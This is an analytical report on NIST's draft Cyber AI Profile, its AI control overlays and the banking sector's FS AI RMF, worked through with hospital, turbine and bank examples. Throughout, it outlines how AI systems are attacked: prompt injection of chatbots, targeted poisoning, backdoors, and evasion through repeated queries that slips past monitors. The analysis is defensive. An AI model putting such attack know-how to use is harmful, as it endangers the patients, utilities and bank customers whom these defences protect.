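Authenticating users (PR.AA-03) and keeping software up to date (PR.PS-02) both get a 3. In an appendix, Megas and colleagues suggest that an organisation might start with only the high-priority rows. A hospital that did so would sort its network traffic into four groups, one of them for AI tools (ID.AM-03), before it checked how people log in. Megas and colleagues do write that foundational "does not equate to low priority", and the security programme they assume would already include authentication. But the Change Healthcare attack showed that a company can require strong authentication and still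 miss a server. A hospital would be safer if it confirmed that the standard practices were in place on the AI system's own servers and accounts before starting on the rows with a 1.

### Whether anyone can audit the advice

Some of the high-priority advice would be simple to check. An auditor could check whether the hospital has a separate account for the assistant (PR.AA-01), a history of the assistant's configuration settings (PR.PS-01) or a record of where its training data came from (ID.AM-07).

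Other advice is much harder to verify. In three of the six high-priority entries under Govern (GV.OC-04, GV.OC-05 and GV.RR-04), Megas and colleagues recommend that people understand how an AI system makes decisions. Taken literally, this means someone at the hospital should be able to explain why the assistant told one patient to come in and another to wait.

The drafters give reasons to doubt that this is possible. They describe AI systems as more "opaque" and harder to predict than other computer systems. Under ID.RA-07, they write that it can be "difficult (or impossible)" to know how a change will affect a model without making the change and testing the result. Participants at the 2025 workshop also described difficulty in interpreting AI-driven decisions. If the engineers who modify a model cannot predict its behaviour, a nurse who has seen a training slide will not be able to either.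 The drafters' references for GV.OC-04 and GV.OC-05 include *Explainability for Large Language Models*, a 2023 survey by Zhao and colleagues, but it reviews research and does not give hospitals a procedure to follow.

The literal reading works for some systems the draft counts as AI. For example, a loan officer can follow a short decision tree from top to bottom and see why it rejected an application. The difficulty arises because the draft doesn't define AI, and so gives the same instruction for decision trees and language models.

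For a language model, the hospital could aim for a more modest kind of understanding by writing down which records the assistant can retrieve, what instructions the vendor has given it, which replies need a person's approval and what kinds of mistake it is known to make. Staff could look for those mistakes by running the assistant on several hundred old messages that clinicians had already answered, and repeat the test whenever the vendor changed the model. The hospital could check that the people supervising the assistant understood its limits by showing them replies with a few planted errors and recording how many they caught. An auditor could inspect the documentation and results, and repeat the tests.

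These tests would measure performance on ordinary messages. An attacker chooses messages that make the assistant fail, so a low error rate on last year's correspondence is weak evidence that the assistant is secure. The hospital would need separate tests in which people try to manipulate it. The draft mentions such exercises, known as red teaming, in the general column for ID.IM-02, but under Secure that row gets a 3 and the standard phrase.

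The most practical part of the advice is to tell users what to do when the system makes a mistake. A hospital can write a procedure, name a person to call and hold a drill. If the next version of the Profile listed this separately from the demand to understand the model's decisions, organisations would at least know which part they could complete.

### Comments and revisions

NIST held a second workshop in January 2026, during the comment period, and received more than 1,400 comments across the two occasions. It summarised the main themes from the workshop but did not report how many people raised each one, so a theme might reflect a broad consensus or a few persistent participants. Attendees generally supported the project, and their requests mostly match the weaknesses that appear when one tries to apply the draft.

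Participants wanted more examples of AI agents. The Secure column mentions agents only in scattered remarks. In PR.PS-05, for instance, the drafters advise restricting or forbidding an agent's ability to run arbitrary code. They do not follow any one agent through the Functions.

Participants also suggested use cases from operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment. No entry in the Secure column mentions OT, even though the draft gives power grids as an example of where organisations use AI. NIST has since started a separate AI RMF profile for critical infrastructure. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines this profile, which includes OT.

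Testing was a common difficulty, and participants discussed performance metrics, benchmarks and certification. The draft has little on testing beyond a warning, under ID.IM-01, that accuracy is often a poor measure. The warning is sound, because if one message in a thousand is malicious, a filter that lets every message through is 99.9% accurate but catches nothing. Megas and colleagues leave each organisation to choose a better measure and decide what result is good enough.

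Participants described new accountability arrangements, such as chief AI officers and governance bodies with members from several departments, but did not settle who should answer for an AI system's security. The draft's general advice under GV.RR-02, which it rates 3 under Secure, is to make a human responsible for what an AI system does. The hospital would still have to choose between the manager who approved the assistant, the technician who set its permissions and the clinician whose patients it answers, although the vendor controls the model. Participants regarded human review as the current standard for accountability, but it offers little protection if the reviewer has hundreds of replies to approve and cannot recognise a manipulated one.

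Participants also asked NIST not to make the guidance too specific, because detailed advice would soon be out of date. This conflicts somewhat with the requests for agent examples and testing guidance, but the CSF already keeps its outcomes in a stable document and its implementation examples and references online, where NIST can revise them separately. The Profile could do the same, with priorities that rarely change and worked examples and tests that carry dates and change often. Participants also asked for a filterable workbook and a machine-readable version. Either would make these updates easier and help a hospital see the Secure, Defend and general advice on one outcome together.

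NIST discussed several of these points in three online sessions in the spring. According to NIST's announcement (2026), they covered the Profile's content and wording on 28 April, agents and "zero trust" on 5 May, and delivery formats on 12 May. Zero trust is a security approach in which a system checks every access request, even one from inside the organisation's own network. The agenda for the first session, in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), has one discussion on the proposed priorities and another on the phrase "standard practices". NIST was therefore reconsidering both elements that the count above depends on.

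The official reports on the two workshops came out on 3 August 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026), which covers the January workshop, lists governance, the stability of the Profile over time and the ways attackers can reach AI systems among the main themes. After the order of 29 September on the term "super intelligence", NIST changed the title on its project page to *Cyber SI Profile* but still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments". The next version will be what NIST calls the Initial Public Draft, followed by the final Profile. A hospital or bank can use the December draft now as a list of questions to ask about its AI systems, but if it writes the draft's priorities into a contract or policy, it should record which version they came from.

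## NIST's draft security controls for AI systems

A hospital that follows the draft Profile will add "adversarial input" to its list of vulnerabilities, but the Profile doesn't specify how often to look for it or how to verify that the hospital has looked. NIST leaves such details to controls. Under RA-05, the vulnerability-scanning control in SP 800-53, an organisation specifies how often it scans, and NIST publishes a companion guide for assessors to check this. In *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays*, Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) of NIST describe existing guidelines for AI security as "often very high-level" and see a need for ones that assessors can apply consistently.

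NIST intends to meet this need with control overlays, which are selections of SP 800-53 controls that it is adapting to AI. It called the series COSAiS until October 2026 and now calls it COSIS. NIST already has an overlay for operational technology, and it launched the AI series in August 2025 with a concept paper (NIST, 2025). Organisations do not have to use the overlays, according to NIST's FAQ for the project. The most detailed part so far is an outline that NIST prepared for the January workshop on the Profile (NIST, 2026). It contains adapted text for 11 controls.

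### Five use cases and five reports

NIST plans an overview and four overlays, which together cover five use cases.

| Report | Subject | Planned scope |
|---|---|---|
| NISTIR 8605 | Overview and methodology | Assumptions and instructions common to all the overlays |
| NISTIR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | Predicting equipment failure; screening job applicants |
| NISTIR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI | Staff who use a language model to write summaries or analyse data |
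| NISTIR 8605C | AI developers | Links between SP 800-53 and NIST's advice on developing AI securely |
| NISTIR 8605D | AI agents | Two use cases: single agents, and several agents working together |

NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* gives credit underwriting as another example of predictive AI, so a bank could apply 8605A to its loan model. An organisation that runs several kinds of AI can combine overlays.

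The hospital's assistant from the earlier example is harder to match to a use case. Pillitteri and Vassilev describe the generative use case as one for "internal users", but the assistant answers patients, and anyone who can register as a patient can send it a hostile message. The hospital could borrow most of the generative overlay but would have to decide for itself which safeguards a system open to the public needs.

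### How NIST builds an overlay

NIST builds each overlay in three steps:

1. It takes the attacks in its taxonomy and lists the SP 800-53 controls that could prevent or limit each one. Pillitteri and Vassilev illustrate this with model poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the model itself. They name 11 candidate controls, from least privilege to supply-chain checks, and leave the list open.
2. It identifies the controls that it assumes an organisation already has. These are the ones in the moderate baseline, a standard selection from SP 800-53 for systems whose compromise would cause serious but not catastrophic harm.
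3. It adapts controls to the use case. It can fill in a blank, change the requirement itself, or add to the "discussion", the explanatory text that follows the requirement.

The second step removes only some of the baseline controls. Five of the 11 worked controls are in the baseline, and NIST keeps them because AI changes how an organisation should apply them. The other six go beyond the baseline.

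In the third step, NIST adds discussion to all 11 controls and fills in a blank in one of them, RA-05, but does not change any requirement. Assessors judge an organisation against the requirements, and the discussion is only guidance. A company could therefore ignore almost everything the overlay adds about AI and still pass an assessment. NIST may go further in the full draft, since it asked reviewers to suggest new controls.

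NIST also has to decide how long the overlay should be. The outline lists 48 more candidate controls without adapted text. Some, such as automatic voltage control, make sense for any server room but have no obvious connection to AI. According to the slides for NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026), the agency asked participants whether the list was too long and whether there was a "magic number" of controls that would keep an overlay usable.

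### A model that predicts equipment failure

One of NIST's two use cases for predictive AI is a model that uses sensor data to predict which equipment will fail and automatically orders maintenance. The model's owner then updates it based on the maintenance the equipment actually needed. The model may run on the owner's machines or in a vendor's cloud.

NIST's adapted controls are easier to judge against a particular system, though the outline does not apply them to this example. If a power company uses such a model on its turbines, an attacker might want the model to miss a failing bearing, or to raise so many false alarms that maintenance crews stop trusting it.

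| Control | Ordinary use | What NIST adds for predictive AI | Attacks NIST lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-06, least privilege | People and programs get only the access they need | The same limits for models and training pipelines | Model poisoning, data poisoning |
| RA-05, vulnerability scanning | The organisation scans at intervals it chooses | Scans at deployment and after significant changes to the model or pipeline, as well as at intervals | Targeted poisoning, model poisoning |
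| CM-04, impact analysis | The organisation studies the security effects of a change before making it | Analysis of the data pipeline and of the model's behaviour | Evasion |
| SI-03(08), unauthorised commands | The system detects commands that nobody authorised | A check for system commands in incoming data | Model poisoning |

Under AC-06, NIST suggests giving each program that handles the model a separate identity. The power company could allow its training pipeline to read maintenance records and save new versions of the model, but allow the live prediction service only to read the current version. An intruder who took over the prediction service could not alter the model. This is probably the most dependable of the four controls because it works even if nobody understands how the model reaches its predictions. It does not help against a compromised sensor, since sensors need permission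 to send readings.

The advice on impact analysis (CM-04) is also useful. If the company fitted sensors that took readings twice as often, it would ordinarily check whether they gave attackers a way into the network. NIST warns that minor configuration changes "could significantly alter model behavior", so the company would also check whether the model still recognised past failures in data from the new sensors. But NIST lists evasion as the attack for CM-04, and the analysis would help against evasion only if the company also tested whether the change had made the model easier to fool, which NIST does not mention.

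The check for commands in SI-03(08) resembles a standard defence against SQL injection, an attack in which someone enters database commands into a field meant for ordinary text. A temperature reading should be a number, so the company can reject anything else. This protects the software around the model but does little to stop poisoning, because a false reading of 80 degrees looks as valid as a true one.

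Two other controls seem better suited to that problem. The company could use SI-07, on integrity, to detect an unauthorised change to the stored model, and SI-10, on input validation, to reject physically implausible readings. Pillitteri and Vassilev included both controls in their example of model poisoning, but the January outline lists them only among the 48 candidates.

### Scanning a model for vulnerabilities

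A conventional scanner compares the software on a computer with a list of known flaws. This works for the machine learning libraries that NIST adds to RA-05, although they change often and need frequent checks. NIST also wants organisations to consider "model artifacts", which include the weights, but it does not explain how to scan them.

No comparable list exists for the weights of a model that a company has trained on data from its own turbines. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to audit weights the way they can often audit open-source software. They also cite theoretical work on backdoors that no test could detect, though it is unclear whether anyone could use these in practice. NIST has tested backdoor detection methods for TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency.

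A clean scan of the turbine system would therefore mean that its software had no known flaws. It would not show whether someone had poisoned the model, even though both attacks that NIST lists for RA-05 are forms of poisoning. The company would also need to test the model's behaviour, and NIST could make this clearer by asking for the two results separately.

NIST's recommended timing could also let the turbine model change a great deal over a year without triggering a scan, if no single update with new maintenance results counts as "significant". The company should therefore also compare each new version with one from several months earlier. In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuous monitoring and updating as the security model for AI (NIST, 2026).

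### Attacks without a dependable control

Poisoning that degrades the whole model is fairly easy to notice. Vassilev and colleagues write that ordinary performance measures usually reveal the drop in accuracy. The power company might still need months to be sure, because turbines rarely fail.

Targeted poisoning is much harder to catch. The attacker changes the model's predictions for only a few chosen cases, so overall accuracy hardly changes. Vassilev and colleagues call these attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against" and cite an impossibility result for attacks on a whole subgroup, such as all turbines of one make. They suggest restricting access to the training data, cleaning it and verifying where it came from. NIST's adapted text for AC-06 covers access restrictions, but provenance (SR-04) is still only a candidate.

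Regular updates give an attacker repeated opportunities. In the draft Profile's example, a network monitor learns to ignore an intruder. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar attack on intrusion detectors in industrial plants. Operators often retrain these detectors because a plant's normal signals drift, and the attacker imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining.

The turbine model has some protection against this because it is trained on the maintenance that technicians found turbines actually needed. But if the model wrongly predicts that a turbine is healthy, no inspection will be triggered, and nobody will record the fault until the turbine breaks down. The company could reduce this risk by inspecting a few turbines at random, whatever the model predicts.

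Evasion also lacks a general solution. According to Vassilev and colleagues, three kinds of defence have held up reasonably well: training on manipulated examples, adding random noise and taking the most likely answer, and mathematically verifying the model. All of them reduce accuracy or require more computation, and verification does not scale well to large models. Other defences have a poor record. Researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs in one study and 13 defences in another, and later work found that detecting such inputs is as hard as resisting them.

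In SI-04(02), on real-time monitoring, NIST writes as if companies could buy automated tools that identify poisoning and evasion attempts. A company could install a monitoring product, record the control as complete and remain vulnerable to a skilled attacker. The product could still be worth having, because many attackers are less skilled. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector could not classify with confidence. They found 100 adversarial examples, made with simple tricks such as cropping and blurring images.

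The danger also depends on who can reach the model. Attackers without access to a model's internals can often evade it after fewer than 1,000 queries. An outsider would struggle to send even one query to a turbine model on a closed network, but NIST's other predictive use case, a model that screens CVs, accepts documents from the public. The same overlay is meant to cover both, so its users will have to set very different priorities.

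NIST's links between attacks and controls are also incomplete. The taxonomy has 15 distinct types of attack on predictive AI, but the 11 worked controls refer to only ten of them, omitting both types of backdoor poisoning. Some links look like mistakes. For example, the text for SI-04(02) mentions poisoning and evasion, but the only attack listed beneath it is model extraction. NIST presents the controls as illustrations and says its list is unfinished, so it may fix these gaps in the full draft.

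### The assumption of a moderate baseline

The overlays are meant for organisations that already have the moderate baseline in place. The method that Pillitteri and Vassilev presented in September 2025 assumed only that an organisation had a security programme and had chosen controls to suit its risks. Its final step was to compare the AI controls with the organisation's existing ones. By January 2026, NIST had added the moderate baseline to the assumptions and marked the comparison for the predictive overlay as still to be determined.

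The assumption keeps the overlays short. Without it, NIST would have to repeat much of SP 800-53 in each one, which would make the parts about AI hard to find. It also suits federal agencies, which have to use SP 800-53 anyway. But many private hospitals and utilities do not have to use it and may never have compared their safeguards with the baseline. Even organisations that must use it may lack effective safeguards, as HHS's security programme has repeatedly been rated "Not Effective".

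The AI controls would be less effective in an organisation that lacked the basic safeguards they rely on. SI-03(08), for example, is an enhancement, or addition, to the basic control for protection against malicious code. NIST may include an enhancement in an overlay without the basic control because it assumes the organisation already has that control. For SI-04(02), it assumes that monitoring tools already analyse "all IT-related activity". A small utility that monitors only its billing system could install a tool to watch the turbine model and still miss an intruder changing maintenance records on another server.

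For other systems, the moderate baseline may be too low. Federal standards reserve a high level for systems whose compromise could have severe or catastrophic effects, including deaths. A model that only schedules inspections probably belongs at the moderate level, but one that can shut down turbines during a heatwave might need the high level. NIST has not outlined an overlay for high-impact AI systems.

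In a footnote to the outline, NIST promises to revisit the assumption, and at the workshop it asked participants whether the moderate baseline captures the risks of AI and what could replace it. NIST could list, beside each AI control, the ordinary controls it depends on. This would be a small change, since the outline already has a line for assumptions under every control. A hospital could then check the prerequisites for one model before trying to meet the baseline across the whole organisation.

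### The missing drafts

The overlays are well behind schedule. NIST first aimed to publish a draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. Its January outline moved the target for the overview and the predictive overlay to the third fiscal quarter, which ended on 30 June 2026. In May, Pillitteri expected the predictive draft in the summer and the one on agents by early autumn, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). She said NIST wanted to "get something out quickly, because we realize adoption is happening now".

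None of these targets appears to have been met. The newest overlay document on the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, is still the January outline, although NIST updated the page on 20 October 2026 to change the project's name. NIST gives no reason there for the delay. In January, it planned to finish the whole series in 2027, "pending available resources".

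The taxonomy behind the overlays is being revised. Vassilev and colleagues released a draft of a new edition on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. The draft concentrates on attacks on AI agents and indexes them separately (NIST, 2026). The separate index should help with drafting the agent overlay, since the 2025 edition indexes attacks only on predictive and generative AI. The links in the January outline will also need to be checked against the new edition. A power company that cannot wait can do its own mapping from the 2025 taxonomy and SP 800-53, which are both final, and use the 11 worked controls as examples.

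## Banks and the Treasury-backed AI risk framework

Banks have had a finished AI framework since February 2026, while NIST's Profile and overlays are still drafts. The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework (FS AI RMF) contains 230 control objectives with examples of evidence for each, detail that the draft Profile lacks. But it is based on the AI RMF, even though the industry had already adapted the CSF into a form examiners could check.

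### The CSF in bank examinations

The industry's version of the CSF is the CRI Profile, named after the Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial institutions and trade associations. The institute rewrote the CSF's broad outcomes as statements that a firm answers and supports with evidence. For least privilege (PR.AA-05), a bank would say whether it limits each account to the access its user needs, and an examiner could ask to see the access reviews that support a "yes". The number of statements depends on how much damage a firm's failure could do to the financial system, and ranges from about 200 for the smallest firms to more than 300 for the largest. The institute also linked the statements to regulators' requirements, so that a bank can give several regulators the same answer. It added a seventh Function, Extend, for suppliers.

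Until 2025 many banks relied instead on the Cybersecurity Assessment Tool from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which US bank regulators coordinate their examinations. The FFIEC retired the tool on 31 August 2025 and referred banks to newer resources, including CSF 2.0 and the CRI Profile, but did not require banks to use any of them. These changes made the CSF a more obvious choice for a bank's self-assessment.

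### Who wrote the AI framework

The Treasury Department released the FS AI RMF on 19 February 2026, with a glossary of AI terms. The department's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* presents both as part of the President's AI Action Plan. According to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*, two groups ran the project: a council of more than 70 industry organisations, including JPMorganChase and Mastercard, and a committee of 18 federal and state regulatory bodies. The Cyber Risk Institute was a co-author, and more than 100 financial institutions took part.

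No firm has to adopt the framework, as Braswell (2026) confirms in *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*. The partnership describes it as "industry-led" in a passage that Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs* quotes. FTI Consulting's *Banking's AI Rulebook* (2026) overstates the framework's authority by calling it a "new regulatory sheriff". Much of the published commentary comes from firms that sell help with the framework. Contributors to the framework wrote the most detailed account, KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026), and advertise their services on its last pages.

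### Four stages of adoption

A bank begins with a questionnaire about how it uses AI, comparing its practices with statements on six subjects: business impact, governance, deployment model, third-party AI, organisational goals, and the sensitivity of its data. According to FTI Consulting, the bank starts with the statements for the most advanced stage and works down, stopping at the first stage where any statement applies. Each stage includes all the objectives of the stages below it.

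| Stage | Typical use of AI, in brief | Objectives that apply | Added at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | None in critical functions or decisions | 21 | 21 |
| Minimal | Non-critical tasks, with no customer-facing systems or sensitive data | 126 | 105 |
| Evolving | Some influence on outcomes, but not on critical decisions | 193 | 67 |
| Embedded | Autonomous decisions in critical functions, with sensitive data or in-house models | 230 | 37 |

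Because a single matching statement is enough, the stage reflects a bank's most demanding use of AI more than its size. A small lender that built one model to approve loans automatically could be at the Embedded stage, with the same 230 objectives as a multinational bank.

The boundaries between stages are open to interpretation, even among consultancies that have studied the same questionnaire. FTI Consulting considers a hypothetical mid-sized bank with a customer chatbot and a ChatGPT subscription for its staff. It treats the choice between Minimal and Evolving as a judgement call, but recommends Evolving because underestimating adoption could leave out controls the bank needs. KPMG describes banks at the Minimal stage as having no customer-facing AI, which leaves less room for doubt. The choice determines whether 67 objectives apply to the bank.

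The bank also needs to know where it uses AI before it can answer the questionnaire. An inventory is one of the tasks in the framework (GV-1.6), and its six objectives range from finding tools that staff adopted without permission to analysing risk across all the bank's systems. FTI Consulting suggests making a rough inventory first and refining it later. This is sensible because staff use of ChatGPT is the hardest to classify. If one employee pastes in a customer's loan application, the bank is handling sensitive data with AI, even if its managers said otherwise in the questionnaire.

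### One objective, from risk to evidence

The main working document is a matrix that keeps the AI RMF's Functions, Categories and Subcategories and adds the 230 objectives beneath them, usually three to five per Subcategory. Each objective has a risk statement, implementation guidance, and a link to one of the AI RMF's principles of trustworthy AI. A separate reference guide of more than 400 pages gives five sample controls for each objective, 1,150 in all, along with examples of evidence.

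GV-6.1.1, on choosing suppliers, is one of the objectives most relevant to security. A bank that wanted to buy a model for spotting fraudulent card payments might apply it as follows:

1. It writes the risk statement. Firms may adapt the framework's wording to their own risks, so this bank could write that a supplier with weak security might let a criminal alter the fraud model or steal payment data.
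2. It adopts the objective. In Braswell's summary, the organisation sets up a process for evaluating and selecting third-party AI, with criteria that cover security, privacy, due diligence and contracts.
3. It chooses controls. The bank could forbid anyone to sign the contract until its security team knows who can change the model and where the training data came from. The team could also test the model on fraudulent payments that it has altered to look ordinary.
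4. It keeps evidence, such as the supplier's answers, the test results, the signed approval, and the file on a supplier that it turned down.

The last file may be the most informative. A folder containing only approvals could mean that every supplier was good, or that the review never rejects any. The test results matter too, but they show only how the model handled the tricks the team thought of.

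KPMG cautions that the sample evidence may not satisfy a regulator or auditor, and that a bank should weigh the value of any evidence against the cost of producing it. The law firm Lowenstein expects examiners to ask who owns each control, which system enforces it and what shows that it works. An answer found only in a "policy binder" would be harder to defend than one in a system log.

### What became of security

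The AI RMF was probably chosen for its scope. Banks already had the CRI Profile for cybersecurity, but they also needed to know whether a lending model discriminates, whether they can explain a refusal to a customer, and whether a forecast is accurate. The CSF has no outcomes on any of these. KPMG calls the new framework a supplement to a firm's existing risk management and lists the CRI Profile among its references, so banks are meant to use both the framework and the Profile.

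Measure 2.7, on security and resilience, is the main Subcategory on attacks in the AI RMF. It is one of 22 Subcategories under Measure, which together contain 59 of the 230 objectives, so only a handful of the objectives are likely to deal mainly with attacks on AI. Others cover security as part of a wider subject.

| Concern | Main location | What a bank does there |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the AI system | Measure 2.7 | Evaluates security and resilience |
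| Suppliers' security | GV-6.1.1, MG-3.1.5 | Screens suppliers, then monitors their risks and contracts |
| Leaks through staff | GV-1.2.3 | Sets rules on what employees may enter into AI tools |
| Incidents, whatever the cause | MG-4.1.6 | Prepares response procedures |
| Model error | MS-2.4.1 | Monitors performance in production |
| Explanation | Measure 2.9 | Evaluates whether people can interpret the outputs |
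| Fairness | Measure 2.11 | Evaluates bias |

Under Measure 2.7, NIST suggests recording the conditions and results of red-team exercises, limiting how fast users can send queries, and sharing attack patterns with incident databases, among other actions listed on myctrl.tools. Limiting the query rate is a practical defence against someone who probes a fraud model to find out which payments it lets through, but it would be less effective against a criminal who spreads the queries over thousands of stolen cards.

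A bank can also sort the matrix by principle to group the objectives marked "secure and resilient". But KPMG notes that the matrix lists only the primary principle for each objective, although several may apply. Sorting this way could therefore miss an objective on data quality that would also help against poisoning.

The larger difficulty is that a bank may miss an attack because two teams each have half the evidence. Suppose a criminal poisons the fraud model so that it approves payments to certain merchants. The team that monitors accuracy under MS-2.4.1 might see slightly more missed fraud and attribute it to changing customer habits. The security team, working from the CRI Profile, might see an unusual login to the server with the training data but find no stolen files. The CSF's Detect and Respond Functions would at least prompt the bank to combine information from several sources.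 A bank could make up for their absence by sending both kinds of alert to the same people.

American Banker views the framework's coverage more favourably. It quotes Ram Varadarajan, head of the security company Acalvio, who wanted the guidance to prioritise data poisoning and prompt injection and to require automatic "circuit breakers" for misbehaving agents. American Banker considers that request met because the framework includes mechanisms for shutting down systems that perform inconsistently. But a shutdown mechanism is useful only once someone notices the problem, and targeted poisoning is difficult to notice. American Banker's word "mandating" is also too strong, because the framework is voluntary.

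Other finance groups have given attacks on AI more prominence. FS-ISAC, the network through which financial firms share information about threats, covered prompt injection, poisoning, model theft and excessive permissions in *Adversarial AI Frameworks* (2024), though it placed them in the same taxonomy as bias and toxicity. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, puts security risks in their own category in its AI governance framework, with separate entries for data poisoning, prompt injection and tampering with the underlying model. A bank's security team could use either list to specify what "security" covers when it applies GV-6.1.1.

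### What makes a voluntary framework matter

Treasury officials doubted that financial firms would adopt the CSF unprompted, and the same doubt may apply to the FS AI RMF. Its influence depends largely on bank examiners, who inspect banks regularly and can require them to correct problems. Lowenstein predicts that examiners will use the framework's 230 objectives to organise their questions, much as they have used FFIEC standards for information technology. This is plausible because the matrix already resembles an examiner's spreadsheet, but regulators have so far issued their own documents.

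Federal regulators have also loosened their older guidance on model risk. Since 2011, SR 11-7 had set out how US banks should develop, validate and monitor the models they rely on. Regulators replaced it two months after the release of the FS AI RMF, which lists it as a reference. *Model Risk Management* (2026), dated 17 April and issued by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announces the new version. The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators describe as "novel and rapidly evolving". They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and write that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism".

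The guidance still covers a model that scores payments for fraud if it uses statistical methods, but it does not cover a chatbot. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers must themselves sort out many of the concerns about AI. The exclusion has a reasonable basis, since validation methods designed for a credit score do not transfer easily to a system that writes free text. But these are the systems that security teams understand least, and the exclusion left banks with the least official guidance on them. The regulators promised a request for information on the subject but had not issued it when CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) appeared in July.

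Examiners were nonetheless asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use. That month, Harker (2026) argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners had tools they could use without new rules. State attorneys general wanted Congress to act, a position that Pape (2026) contrasted in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* with the federal agencies' decision to leave AI agents out of their guidance.

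The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November, when it issued a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). The framework has 16 components, including cybersecurity, and applies mainly to generative AI and agents. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and suggests classifying each use by the consequences of failure, the authority the bank has given the system and the degree of human oversight (OCC, 2026). By that standard, a simple rules-based program that can initiate payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

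This seems a better starting point for security than the adoption questionnaire, which assigns the whole bank a single stage. An attacker who takes over the payments program can move money, while one who manipulates the drafting tool still has to fool the employee who reads the draft. The cybersecurity component is also closer to the CSF. It includes access management, data and model integrity, monitoring, incident response and recovery, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), and examiners may count an agent's permissions and tools as part of what an attacker could exploit.

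Morrison Foerster adds that the OCC's framework creates no enforceable requirements. Examiners may also find it harder to press a bank that has done little. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has urged regulators to scrap recent policies that set a higher threshold for criticising banks, arguing that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* explains that, under the OCC's revised enforcement policy, a practice that leads to enforcement action against a large bank might not do so at a community bank.

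A binding New York rule requires companies licensed by the state's Department of Financial Services, including state-chartered banks and insurers, to assess their cyber risks, use multi-factor authentication, oversee their suppliers' security and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Each year a company's top executive and its head of security must certify that it complied or admit that it did not. In a letter of 16 October 2024, the department explained how these duties apply to AI. The letter added no new requirements, and much of it concerns criminals who use AI, for instance to imitate an executive's voice. But the department also advised companies to cover their own and their suppliers' use of AI in risk assessments, to watch for unusual queries that might be attempts to extract private data, and to block staff from entering such data into public AI tools.

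The advice on queries gives a bank's security team something specific to build, and the bank must sign off on its wider risk assessment. But the rule does not apply to national banks, and a company can comply without testing whether its chatbot can be manipulated.

### Shared suppliers and changing models

Most banks will buy generative AI or build on someone else's model. The FS AI RMF addresses this with objectives on selecting suppliers, documenting their risks, agreeing service levels and monitoring contracts. These objectives cover one bank's relationship with its own suppliers, but a weakness in a widely used model can affect many banks at once. A message that tricks one bank's chatbot into revealing account details might also work on a competitor's chatbot built on the same model, and an outage at the model's developer would stop both chatbots. The Change Healthcare attack harmed many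 hospitals in a similar way, through a supplier they shared. In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, named reliance on a small number of AI suppliers as a vulnerability.

Buying from two vendors may not reduce concentration if both resell the same developer's model. A bank can find this out by recording the underlying model for every product in its inventory. But no bank can see its competitors' inventories, so only regulators could measure concentration across the sector. The OCC's examiners may look at whether a bank's internal reports cover concentrations, which would give them some of the data. They would have to combine it with information from state regulators, who supervise most banks, though not the largest ones. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and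 Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports, citing six people, that in October regulators were already stepping up efforts to contain AI risks.

A supplier can also change a model after the bank has approved it. Suppose the chatbot's developer releases a version that follows instructions more closely. Customers may get better answers, but the chatbot may also start to obey a malicious instruction that the old version ignored. The bank's own software has not changed, so its usual process for approving updates might never start. The April guidance on model risk includes advice on validating vendors' products, but it excludes generative models, which are largely the ones that suppliers update most often.

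The OCC's November framework partly addresses this. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, a bank may reassess a use of AI after a material change, and may adjust how often it validates a model based on how quickly the model changes and its reliance on outside suppliers. A bank can do this only if it knows that something has changed. It could ask the supplier to agree in the contract to give notice of changes and, where the supplier allows it, stay on a fixed version until it finishes its own tests. It could also send the chatbot the same set of ordinary and hostile messages every day and investigate when the answers shift, which would catch changes that the supplier did not announce. Staying on an old version is also risky, because the update may contain the fix for a known attack.

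### Clarity or paperwork

The argument for having 230 objectives is that vague principles are hardest to apply in organisations with the fewest specialists. A community bank told to "manage third-party risk" has to work out what that involves, but GV-6.1.1 gives it a list of criteria and sample evidence to compare with its own files. David Brumley of the security company Bugcrowd told American Banker that a significant gap in AI security was whether small and mid-sized firms could reasonably manage the risks of third-party AI. Common objectives could help because a supplier could prepare one set of answers for hundreds of banks. A bank at the Initial stage also has only 21 objectives to consider.

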